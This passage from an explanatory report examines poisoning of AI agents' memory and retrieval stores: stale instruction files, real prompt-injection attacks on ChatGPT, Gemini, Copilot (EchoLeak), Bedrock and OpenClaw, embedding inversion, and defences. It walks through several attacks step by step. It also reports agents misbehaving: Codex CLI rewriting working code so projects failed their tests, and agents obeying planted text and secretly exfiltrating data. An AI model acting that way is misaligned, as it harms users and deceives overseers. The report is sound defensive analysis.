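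A project may give no such signal when the outdated line describes a convention. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol), then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In a quarter of its 80 runs, Codex CLI changed existing code that already worked so that it followed the file. All but three of those 20 runs ended with the project failing its own tests.

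The 90.1% isn't simply an error rate, because a file that disagrees with the code could contain a new rule the team hasn't applied yet. Adding one sentence that told the agent to follow existing code when it conflicts with the documentation reversed the result, with 91.4% of choices following the code.

Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to the program presenting the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to give less authority. If they are right, an outdated note that loads automatically with the agent's instructions may do more harm than the same note returned by a search tool, though their experiment didn't test retrieved notes.

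*Codified Context* (2026) reports that outdated documents at least twice led agents working on a large software project to write code that conflicted with recent changes.

The closest evidence on an outdated search index comes from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which compared models with and without code snippets that showed an old way of calling a function. Models that received the snippets wrote plausible code that used the old call. Models without snippets also tended to fail the task, but not by using the old call. Adding current code reduced the harm, even when the outdated snippets stayed in the context. The comparison doesn't establish how large the effect would be in other projects. Changes to how a function is called are also an especially direct case, because a model can copy the old call unchanged.

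## What has gone wrong in deployed systems?

Reports from deployed products can show that stale or hostile text causes problems outside the laboratory, but not how often. Researchers mostly publish attacks that worked, and users may never notice, or report, that their assistant favours one supplier. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* noted in August 2026 that how well memory attacks work in realistic deployments remains understudied. Most documented cases also involve assistants that keep their memory on a company's servers, so they are only indirect evidence about local vector databases.

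### Outdated advice at Amazon

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to the Financial Times. During one, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. Amazon responded that only one of its recent incidents involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

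A person took the action here, and the wiki was a company's internal site, not a store on a personal device. Amazon didn't identify the incident or explain how the tool read the wiki, so the tool may not have used vector search. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI. It blames a user error and its own systems, which let the error have a broader impact than it should have. This account understates the tool's part, since the error was apparently to follow the tool's advice.

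*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts press reports of a wider pattern. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but that reference was deleted before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, had written that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

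Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI. It also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims. Both sides accept the account of the wiki, which comes from Amazon, so the dispute is about how much AI contributed to the other incidents. Amazon says it has addressed the problem and updated its internal guidance, but it does not say whether it corrected the wiki.

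### Companies that plant recommendations

The best evidence of hostile text in real use concerns advertising. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also contain an instruction to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. One request for an article summary included an instruction to remember a financial blog as "the go-to source for Crypto and Finance related topics".

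Microsoft researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to save whole paragraphs of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools such as CiteMET, a software package for easily adding these buttons to a website. The makers of such tools advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

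These figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any recommendation changed as a result, so the number of affected users is unknown. Its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned recommendation is invented. It did demonstrate the first steps with a fictional website, which an assistant listed as a trusted source after a click on the button. The researchers looked at links in email, so they would have missed buttons on websites if nobody had emailed the links. More than 31 companies are therefore probably doing this.

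The stores involved were the memories of hosted assistants, including Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot and that several previously reported behaviours no longer occur. It found that results on other assistants varied and changed over time.

An instruction that arrives by this route has the same form as a request typed by the user, so a system that records where its notes came from would presumably record the user as the source by mistake.

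### Demonstrations on hosted products

Security researchers have shown more harmful attacks on widely used products. In the four cases below, they attacked their own accounts or test systems.

| Product | How the text arrived | Where it stayed | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 | Web page or document | Saved memories | OpenAI closed the leak, but outside text could still write memories |
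| Gemini, 2024 | Document that the user asked it to summarise | Saved memories | No fix when the researcher published |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Email | The mailbox that Copilot searches | Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May 2025 |
| Amazon Bedrock agent, 2025 | Web page | Summaries of past sessions | No fix, but Amazon recommends protections that the test left off |

The researcher Johann Rehberger carried out the first two. His Embrace The Red blog post *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a web page that gets ChatGPT to save an instruction as a memory. The instruction is to add an invisible image to every reply, with the conversation written into the image's web address. When the app loads the image, it sends the conversation to the attacker's server as part of that address. ChatGPT applied its memories to every new conversation, so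 one visit to the page was enough to leak later conversations too.

OpenAI had partly blocked this kind of leak on its website in December 2023, but its Mac app was still vulnerable. When Rehberger first reported in May 2024 that a web page could plant false memories, OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. He reported the complete attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the app in September. The fix stopped the images from leaking data but didn't stop web pages from writing to memory.

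Later work also exploited ChatGPT's memory. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a file that the user shares puts instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then carries out the attacker's task before answering each question. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes ways to make an attack on ChatGPT persist and to steal private information from its memories.

Gemini generally doesn't call sensitive tools while it processes outside text, which is a defence against such writes. Rehberger got around this by delaying the command, as Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains. In a hidden line of a test document about Albert Einstein, he told Gemini to end its summary with an instruction to save certain facts if the user typed "yes", "sure" or "no", and then to offer more information about Einstein. When the user accepted the offer, Gemini saved that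 the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. Dash and colleagues later tested this kind of delayed command on local agents.

Google rated the problem as unlikely and of low impact. The user does have to keep talking, and Gemini shows a notice with a link whenever it saves a memory. But most people would probably accept a harmless offer, and few check every notice. Techzine reports that Google had responded to an earlier attack by restricting links in Gemini's replies, which closed the known way to leak data, but took no further steps against delayed commands. SafeBreach researchers (2026) later used the same delay to bypass Google's limits on how one of its agents can activate another.

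### EchoLeak

The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as EchoLeak, is the closest of the four to poisoning an indexed document store. Copilot searches a user's mail and files when it answers a question, so anyone who can send the user an email can add text to what it searches. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack by the company Aim Security worked:

1. The attacker sends an email that reads like an ordinary business request to a colleague. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections doesn't flag it.
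2. The user later asks Copilot a question, and the search retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the email and writes confidential details into the address of an image. Microsoft removed ordinary outside links from replies, but missed links in a less common format.
4. The user's program loads the image automatically. It would have blocked an unknown website, so the address goes through a Microsoft Teams service that the program trusts.

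The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the user would have seen at most a broken image. The user didn't have to click anything, but did have to ask a question that caused Copilot to retrieve the email. Reddy and Gujral don't report how often that happened.

Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it before either company made it public in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that users didn't have to do anything and that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind, but this means only that it worked on a product in use. Microsoft scored its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent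 Systems* (2026).

### A summary that kept the attacker's instructions

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a different part of the write path in October 2025. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock, a service for running agents. A model summarises the conversation at the end of each session. In later sessions, the program automatically adds the summary to the agent's instructions without a search, much as OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md.

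The summary prompt puts the conversation between a start tag and an end tag. The attacker's web page contained a fake end tag, then the hostile instructions, then a fake start tag. This made the instructions appear to be outside the conversation, where the developer's own instructions were. The page then repeated them in an invented exchange between user and assistant, which made the model more likely to include them in its summary.

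In the first session, the user asked about national parks and got a normal answer, because the hidden text was written to affect only the later summary. That summary listed the attacker's instructions under a made-up heading about validation. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the agent made the booking and also sent the booking details to the attacker's server by opening a web address that contained them.

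Unit 42 doesn't consider this a flaw in Bedrock, and Amazon says its optional protections against prompt injection would stop the attack. The researchers had left these off, so the demonstration doesn't test that claim. They used one model, Amazon's Nova Premier, and didn't report a success rate. The case shows that Amazon's ordinary summary prompt, unaltered by the researchers, could carry hostile text from one session to the next.

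A second Unit 42 study, from April 2026, found a simpler route on AgentCore, another Amazon platform for agents. A toolkit for new developers set up permissions that let any agent read and change the memory of every other agent in the same account. Amazon replied that nobody should use those permissions in production, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*.

### Agents on the user's own machine

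The evidence on local agents mostly concerns OpenClaw and mostly comes from researchers' tests. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, reviewed four cases from January and February 2026. Two largely involved exposed or vulnerable software. In a third, researchers at the company HiddenLayer built a web page that imitated the markers OpenClaw used to structure the model's input. The model then called a tool that runs commands, and a script added instructions to the text that the agent loads in future sessions. From then on, the attacker could send the agent new commands through a server.

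MITRE also found that OpenClaw stored web pages, the user's commands and the output of add-ons in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. It classed memory poisoning as "demonstrated" and harmful add-ons as "realized", a higher rating that apparently means attackers have used the technique. These add-ons, called skills, are packages that users download from a public site. They run with all of the agent's permissions and can write directly to its memory. Lakera, a security company, also reports confirmed cases of malware delivered through OpenClaw skills. In the fourth case MITRE reviewed, researchers tested this route with a poisoned skill. They exploited a flaw to make the skill look trustworthy, and its download count then passed 4,000 in an hour. MITRE suggests countermeasures but reports no fix for the way OpenClaw stored memory.

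An attack can build up over several messages. In a controlled test, Lakera sent OpenClaw a series of messages on the chat service Discord that gradually changed the agent's stored notes, until the agent ran a malicious program that opened a remote connection to the test machine. Lakera says the test involved no misconfigured software and no trick to get past a prompt-injection defence.

An attack that the agent blocks can still end up in its stored notes. ClawBeat's *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* (2026) reports that IronCore Labs tried many direct prompt injections on OpenClaw with models such as GPT-5.4, and the agent blocked them. But OpenClaw's daily notes sometimes repeated the wording of the failed attacks, which included an instruction to archive emails with attachments to the attacker's address. In later sessions, that instruction was part of the agent's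 own trusted notes. ClawBeat's account is a short summary of the company's test, so it is weaker evidence than a full report, but the mechanism is plausible. Laboratory results also suggest that text in such files can strongly affect an agent's actions. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, poisoning one part of a live OpenClaw instance's stored state raised the average success rate of attacks from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%.

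One published attack mostly failed. Eye Security found that an outsider could write text into OpenClaw's log files by hiding it in the data a program sends when it opens a connection. The agent reads these logs when the user asks it to investigate a problem. The planted instructions didn't work reliably, and in one test the agent warned the user that its logs contained a prompt injection. Researchers have less reason to publish failed attacks, so the successful ones above may make deployed systems look more vulnerable than they are.

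Other local agents have similar weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that in September 2026 a researcher got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts by asking it to summarise a web page. Anthropic replied that the agent was working as designed. The attack took effect in the same session and needed no store, but code that runs on the user's machine can often also change the agent's memory files, which is how the HiddenLayer attack became permanent.

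Attackers can also reach those files without deceiving a model. In May 2026, criminals uploaded more than 34 malicious packages, in over 384 versions, to three public code libraries that developers install from. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the security company Socket as saying that the campaign, called TrapDoor, targeted developers in fields including cryptocurrency and AI. The packages were built to steal passwords, keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser data. A package that can read a developer's keys can usually also read and rewrite an agent's notes, since both are ordinary files under the same user account.

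## Is a store on the user's own device safer?

A local store exposes its contents to fewer outsiders than a hosted one. But text from hostile web pages and emails can enter it just as easily, other software on the same computer can often change it, and the user has to look after its security. Whether it is safer overall depends mainly on where the language model runs and what else runs on the machine.

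### What still leaves the device

Storing documents locally keeps them private only if the rest of the agent is local too. Suppose the firm's database is on a laptop but its language model runs on another company's servers. When someone asks about the Northfield invoice, the program sends the model the question and the retrieved chunks, including the account number. Each question reveals only a few chunks, but over months these can add up to much of the store. A hosted embedding model, such as OpenClaw's default one, receives even more, because the program has to send it every chunk before anyone can search the store.

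Running everything on the device avoids this but requires a small language model, and some attacks, such as DenialRAG, misled small models far more often than they misled GPT-5.5. A fully local agent can therefore be more private but also more likely to repeat a fraudster's account number. If an agent obeys planted text, it can still email locally stored documents to an attacker.

### Who can add or change entries

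If only one person uses a local store, no other user can plant text in it by asking the agent questions, which is how the MINJA attack works. Hosted services usually keep customers' memories separate too, so a local store mainly protects against mistakes in that separation. This protection is lost if colleagues share the store or a folder it indexes.

Web pages, emails and shared files can carry planted text into either kind of store, as the attacks on OpenClaw and Hermes showed.

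A local store is easier to inspect. OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files, which the user can read and correct in any editor. Some hosted assistants also show users their saved memories, but users have to trust that the list is complete. Checking 10,000 chunks by hand is impractical in either case.

### Other software on the same computer

On a desktop computer, a program normally runs with the rights of the user who started it, so a downloaded game or code library can often open the same files as the agent. Phones are stricter. Android, for example, normally prevents apps from reading each other's private files.

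A program can tamper with the database without processing embeddings. If it changes 2210 to 9034 in the text and leaves the embedding alone, the sentence keeps its similarity of 0.96 and still ranks first. With OpenClaw, the program could edit a memory file instead, and OpenClaw would reindex it within seconds. Sharma tested the effect of inserting entries directly into a store, using 15 scenarios about company policies and similar matters. Without a defence, the agent gave the attacker's false answer in 93% to 100% of trials.

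Embedded databases, which run inside an application instead of on a separate server, do little to prevent this:

- SQLite has no user accounts, so the operating system's file permissions determine who can open a database. Vector extensions that keep their data in the same file have the same limits. The standard version doesn't encrypt the file, though separate extensions can. Its integrity check finds structural damage, not false text.
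- LanceDB also keeps its data in ordinary files when it runs on the user's computer, so a program with access to those files can bypass the agent.
- Chroma, a widely used open-source vector database, can run inside an application or as a server. A login on the server doesn't protect the files from a program that opens them directly.

An application can record where each entry came from, but a program that can rewrite the entry can usually rewrite that record too. Signing entries with a secret key makes such changes detectable if the attacker can't get the key. Sharma advises keeping the key in a secrets manager or dedicated hardware, never in the application's code. Protecting the key is difficult on a personal computer, because an agent that starts without asking for a password has to fetch it from somewhere, and other software running under the same account may be able to fetch it too.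 Encrypting the whole disk protects the files on a stolen laptop that is switched off, but it doesn't protect them from programs that have the user's access.

*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, describes an incident from August 2025 in which attackers used Nx, a system for building software, to distribute malware. The malware searched developers' machines for coding agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and prompted them to search the files and send out login details. The paper doesn't report any changes to stored memories, but malware with that much access could probably have made them. Such malware can often reach a hosted store too, by using the victim's saved login.

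### Databases left open to the internet

A self-run database is much more exposed if it accepts connections from other computers. UpGuard (2025) quotes a warning in Chroma's documentation that the server requires no login by default. Anyone who can reach such a server can read its contents and may be able to change them. UpGuard demonstrated such changes by adding misleading documents to a database, deleting correct ones and replacing others with text that sent users to an attacker's site.

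Security companies have searched the internet for such servers. Trend Micro (2025) counted only those without a login, while UpGuard and Girnus et al. each began by counting all the Chroma servers they could find, so comparing the figures doesn't show how quickly the problem is growing.

| Survey | Date | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| UpGuard | April 2025 | 1,170 Chroma databases, of which 406 returned data without a login |
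| Trend Micro | Published July 2025 | More than 200 Chroma servers and 2,000 Redis servers without a login |
| Girnus and colleagues | September to mid-December 2025 | 2,500 Chroma servers exposed to the internet |

Most of the open databases in UpGuard's survey contained little but test data, but one leaked personal information about people in the Canva Creators programme, and another held an online business's customer support chats. Girnus and colleagues also found 39 exposed hosts running Graphiti as an agent's memory. Such a memory can contain months of conversations and business details.

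Girnus and colleagues used a language model to classify a sample of the documents on open Chroma servers, and it labelled a few dozen as prompt-injection attacks. No person checked the labels, so these could be harmless documents about security. If the labels are right, attackers may already have poisoned some of the stores.

Orca Security, which sells a service for finding exposed databases, reports more serious leaks but gives no counts. One open database contained support tickets in which customers had shared their passwords. Orca's researchers used the passwords to log in to customers' accounts on other platforms.

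These surveys cover machines that anyone on the internet can reach, many of which are probably rented servers. A database on a laptop is much less likely to appear in the surveys, because home and office networks usually block incoming connections.

### Security flaws and updates

Requiring a login didn't protect every Chroma server. In May 2026, Tonglet (2026), in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, described how an outsider could take over one without logging in:

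1. The attacker uploads an embedding model with hostile code to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.
2. The attacker asks the Chroma server to create a new collection using that model, and turns on an option that lets the model's own code run.
3. The server downloads the model and runs the code.
4. The server then checks the login and rejects the request, but by this time the attacker controls the server program and can read its data and keys.

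Tonglet, a researcher at HiddenLayer, reported the flaw to Chroma in February and had received no reply by the time of publication. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) gives it the maximum severity score of 10 and listed no fix as of 14 June 2026. The flaw affects Chroma's Python server from version 1.0.0. Of the exposed Chroma servers Tonglet found, 73% ran that version or a later one. The share at risk is probably lower, because these versions also include a newer server, written in Rust, that doesn't have the flaw.

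HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) reported a second flaw in June. The flaw lets a logged-in user who has permission to edit a collection run code in the same way, and it affects versions 0.4.17 and later. Other vector databases have had flaws too. At a 2025 hacking contest in Berlin, researchers broke into Redis's vector database through an outdated component, according to Trend Micro.

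A Chroma database that runs only inside the agent's program doesn't accept network requests, so these two attacks can't reach it. If the agent instead uses a Chroma server on the same computer, other programs on that computer may be able to send the server the hostile request.

Anyone who runs their own database also has to install its security fixes. Girnus and colleagues found that exposed Chroma servers had typically been running for about as long as their version had existed, which suggests that most owners never update them. The most common version in late 2025 was released that January. It predates the first HiddenLayer flaw but has the second. A hosting company can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. It can also look for attacks across many accounts, whereas the user of a local store can see only what happens on that store.

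### Recovering text from embeddings

A thief who copies a vector database usually gets the original text with it, because the program needs that text for the model's context. But even if the text is encrypted or stored elsewhere, the embeddings can reveal much of it. Reconstructing text from its embedding is called embedding inversion. An attack from 2020 recovered 50% to 70% of a sentence's words, according to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026). The best-known later method, Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023, refines a guess in several rounds:

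1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings reads the stolen embedding and guesses the text.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model that the victim used.
3. A second language model compares the two embeddings and rewrites the guess to bring them closer together.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops improving.

Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the original experiments and added tests with leaked passwords. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried the method on newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. The first four rows come from Seputis and Langerak, and the rest come from Elaasar and Lopes.

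| Embedding model | Text | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Passages of 32 tokens | 94% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | Passages of about 81 tokens | 8% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | Easy passwords | 36% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | Hard passwords | 4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Health-related requests | 47% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General requests | 25% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Wikipedia passages | 14% |
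| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Code | 10% |

The two studies' results aren't directly comparable. For the passages, Seputis and Langerak allowed 50 rounds of correction and kept several guesses per round, while Elaasar and Lopes allowed five rounds with one guess each. A patient attacker might therefore recover more from the newer models. The health-related requests may have been easy because many follow a standard pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, so the 47% doesn't apply to medical records.

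Longer chunks are harder to recover. At about 81 tokens, most of the recovered words were right, but few passages were perfect. At about 127 tokens, on texts unlike those used in training, the score for matching words fell to between 36 and 44 out of 100. From one of OpenClaw's 400-token chunks, a thief would probably learn the subject and some of the names, but not the full text. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often numbers were recovered correctly, so it is unclear whether the thief would learn Northfield's account number.

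An attacker must train Vec2Text separately for each embedding model, using about 5 million pairs of texts and embeddings. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents a method that doesn't need separate training for each model. Zero2Text needs no leaked pairs, only the ability to query the victim's embedding model, according to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026). Querying the model is usually easy with a local agent, since many local embedding models are free to download. Even without the embedding model, an attacker can learn something from a large enough set of embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from an unknown model into a known model's embedding space, which revealed enough to classify the documents and infer sensitive details.

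Storing embeddings less precisely can make it harder to recover the original text from them. When Seputis and Langerak rounded each number to 8 bits, a score for how well phrases in the recovered text matched the original fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on one dataset and from 35.9 to 27.3 on another, with almost no loss in search quality. Their attack was trained on unrounded embeddings, so one trained on rounded embeddings might do better. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that multiplying every embedding by a secret number doesn't help, because dividing each embedding by its length removes that factor.

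Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings the same access controls and retention rules as the text they came from. The owner of a stolen index should assume that the thief has the text and change any passwords in it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes inversion and poisoning under "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" in its 2025 top ten for language-model applications.

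### Deleted entries

In *Ghost Vectors*, researchers deleted 500 of 5,000 entries from a Chroma database. Searches no longer returned them, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file. In a test on 98 biographies of living people, Vec2Text recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places from deleted embeddings. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, which contained a lot of medical shorthand.

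Researchers have proposed encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key when the user deletes them. But when the researchers kept the key in SQLite, it could still be recovered from unused parts of the file after an ordinary deletion. A user can instead rebuild the index from the remaining entries and delete the old files and any backups. Customers of a hosted service usually can't check whether the company has done this.

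### Local and hosted stores compared

Moving the store onto the laptop wouldn't protect the firm from the fraudster's letter about Northfield's account, but it does change several other risks.

| Risk | Store on the user's device | Hosted store | Usually safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company receives the documents | Only if the embedding model, language model or another tool sends them out | The host normally holds all of them | Local |
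| Another customer plants text | Only if people share the store | Possible if the host fails to keep customers separate | Local |
| Planted text arrives by web, mail or shared file | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Other software on the computer reads or changes entries | Often possible through the files | Needs the user's login, which malware may steal | Hosted |
| Strangers connect over the internet | Only if the database accepts outside connections | The service is always online, but the host can guard it | Local, if closed to outside connections |
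| A security flaw stays open | Until the user installs a fix | Until the host installs a fix for everyone | Hosted |
| Nobody notices an attack | The user sees only one store | The host can compare many accounts | Hosted |
| Text goes stale because the device rarely syncs | More likely | Less likely | Hosted |
| Deleted text remains on disk | The user can rebuild the index and delete backups | The user has to trust the host | Local |

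## Which defences against poisoning work, and at what cost?

Developers can try to stop the fraudster's letter when the agent saves it, when a search returns it or when a tool is about to make the payment. Defences earlier in this sequence mostly try to recognise hostile text, which is hard when it looks like an ordinary fact. Later ones can limit the damage without recognising the text, but they also block some useful work.

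### Detecting hostile text before the agent saves it

A detector scans incoming text and flags likely prompt injections. Dash and colleagues ran four published detectors on MPBench, then retrained or adapted three of them to detect memory poisoning. In the table, "open" attacks use commands or repetition, while "disguised" ones look like ordinary facts, records of past tasks or steps in a procedure.

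| Detector | Caught, all attacks | Caught, open | Caught, disguised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 68% | 84% | 42.5% | 1% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 62% | 74% | 42% | 3% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61% | 73% | 43% | 9% |
| PIGuard | 38% | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48% | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 29% | 11% | 53% |

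PromptArmor had the best balance, but it uses a model with 70 billion weights and still missed more than half of the disguised attacks. Retraining made PIGuard much better at catching these attacks but produced 16 times as many false alarms. Retraining helped CommandSans mainly by reducing false alarms, while adapting PromptArmor made it slightly worse.

Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, PromptArmor would raise about 15 false alarms for every hostile document it caught if one document in 1,000 were hostile. Attackers can also try more than once. If the detector's errors were independent, the fraudster would have a 92% chance of getting at least one of three disguised letters past it.

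Polite wording makes detection even harder. Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor with GPT-5.4 mini on their planted emails. It caught 85% of those that contained commands but only 6% of those that contained polite requests or false facts. DataFilter caught none of either kind.

Sharma argues that no fixed filter that judges entries only by their content can guarantee protection, because an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant entry that passes. The theorem is too broad as stated, since a filter that rejects everything would block every hostile entry. But a useful filter has to accept a genuine change to an account number, and a fraudulent one may differ from it by only four digits.

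### Rules on what the agent may save

Dash and colleagues recommend precise limits on what an agent may store, because OpenClaw's stricter saving rule let in less planted text than Hermes's looser one. They didn't test a tightened rule on the same agent. Torres and colleagues tested such rules in a defence called AM-Sentry, which has three saving policies of increasing strictness and an optional screen that rechecks memories when a search returns them.

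The first policy asks a language model only whether an entry will be useful. The second has the model give four scores between 0 and 1, which a program combines:

usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability

danger = type × (1 − origin)

The program saves an entry if its usefulness score is above 0.4 and its danger score is below 0.6. Origin is 1 for the user's own statements and 0.2 for an untrusted email. Type is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. An instruction in an untrusted email therefore scores 0.8 for danger, and the program rejects it. A false account number counts as a fact or as contact information, so its danger score is at most 0.08. If the model rates the number as essential but unreliable, its usefulness score is 0.6, and the program saves it.

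Under the strictest policy, a model call checks text against a seven-point list that includes possible harm, the source and any contradiction with existing memories. A second call then checks whether the text manipulated the first. With three hosted models, this policy let in about 15% of the politely worded attacks, but with Llama 3.1 8B, which ran on a workstation, it let in 77%.

The retrieval screen drops memories that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information or contain instructions from an untrusted source, so it can remove some poisoned memories that the saving policy let through. Without a defence, an average of about 60% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour across all four models. Adding the screen brought that share below 12% on average for the hosted models and to 20% for Llama.

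Capable models lost little usefulness with these defences. Torres and colleagues tested recall and tool use on a simulated working week, and scored answers from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched a reference. With the memory system A-Mem, the screen or the strictest policy lowered that score by 0.01 to 0.04 for GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama lost more because it also rejected many legitimate entries. A longer history would be a harder test, since an entry that seems useless this week may matter in six months.

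### Labels that stay with a note

A provenance label records whether a note came from the user or from outside. Dash and colleagues suggest using these labels to rank outside notes lower or quarantine them. They also suggest keeping outside text separate when the agent decides what to save or summarises a session. They did not test these measures.

Labels must stay attached to text whenever the agent rewrites it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a help-desk agent investigating a failed login. The agent finds a log entry from an outside address containing the claim that a user called Bob is a verified administrator. It accepts the claim, gives Bob administrator rights and saves "Bob has admin" to memory. If the note had kept the log entry's label, a program could later reject it as proof of Bob's rights.

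The simplest method gives everything saved in a session the label of the least trusted text the agent read. Reading one web page then makes every note from that session untrusted, including those based on the user's own words. *AgentKernel* (2026) instead labels each entry separately, which keeps more of the memory usable. But this works only if the program can determine which text each entry came from, and models are unreliable at identifying their sources, so a note based on the fraudster's letter could be labelled as trusted.

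*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Treating everything derived from outside text as untrusted is safer, but could prevent an agent from doing much of its useful work. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a stricter separation, in which new notes start as untrusted candidates and the surrounding program decides which to promote. Promoted notes must fit a fixed structure and carry little authority. This makes it harder to hide a command in a note, but also limits what a note can express. An agent might lose the sentences that record which facts depend on others, and those sentences helped agents handle changes in the MEME tests.

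Sharma's system, SMSR, signs each entry with a code computed from its text, session, time and a secret key, and searches ignore entries without a valid code. This cut the success rate of attacks that insert entries directly into the database from over 90% to zero. It did not stop attacks that save entries through the agent, because the program signs those too. Sharma also recommends changing the key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates all earlier memories. For a personal agent, that would defeat the purpose of long-term memory unless the program re-signed the old entries.

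### Filters and changes at retrieval

Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences in their benchmark of 13 attacks. The table shows how often three of the attacks succeeded on Natural Questions with GPT-4o mini. AgentPoison is used here to make the model refuse to answer, and the other two attacks are used to make it give a false answer.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, natural prose | AgentPoison, adapted |
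|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 83% | 48% |
| Removing text that a language model finds improbable | 60% | 89% | 100% |
| Removing embeddings of unusual length | 61% | 89% | 100% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 4% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 8% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 49% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The two simple filters made almost no difference, because text written by a language model is fluent and its embedding has an ordinary length. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which change how the model uses the retrieved passages, mostly stopped the refusals but not the false answers. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the system answers, did best. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, it raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 68%.

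TrustRAG lowers accuracy even when there is no planted text to remove. During an attack called Phantom, the search returned almost none of the planted passages, so the answers show how the defences affect normal use. Without a defence, 99% of answers were correct, compared with 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that defences like TrustRAG only partly reduce the threat across their datasets. None of the questions concerns a private fact such as an account number.

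### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which has the model answer from one passage, or a small group, at a time and then combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore corrupt the answer from its own group but not the answers from the others. RobustRAG is designed to give a certified bound, which is a proven limit on what an attacker can achieve with a given number of planted passages.

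Suppose a search for Northfield's account returns five passages and the model answers once from each. Each account number it gives counts as one vote. Passages without an account number add no votes, and every planted passage adds one for the fraudster's 9034.

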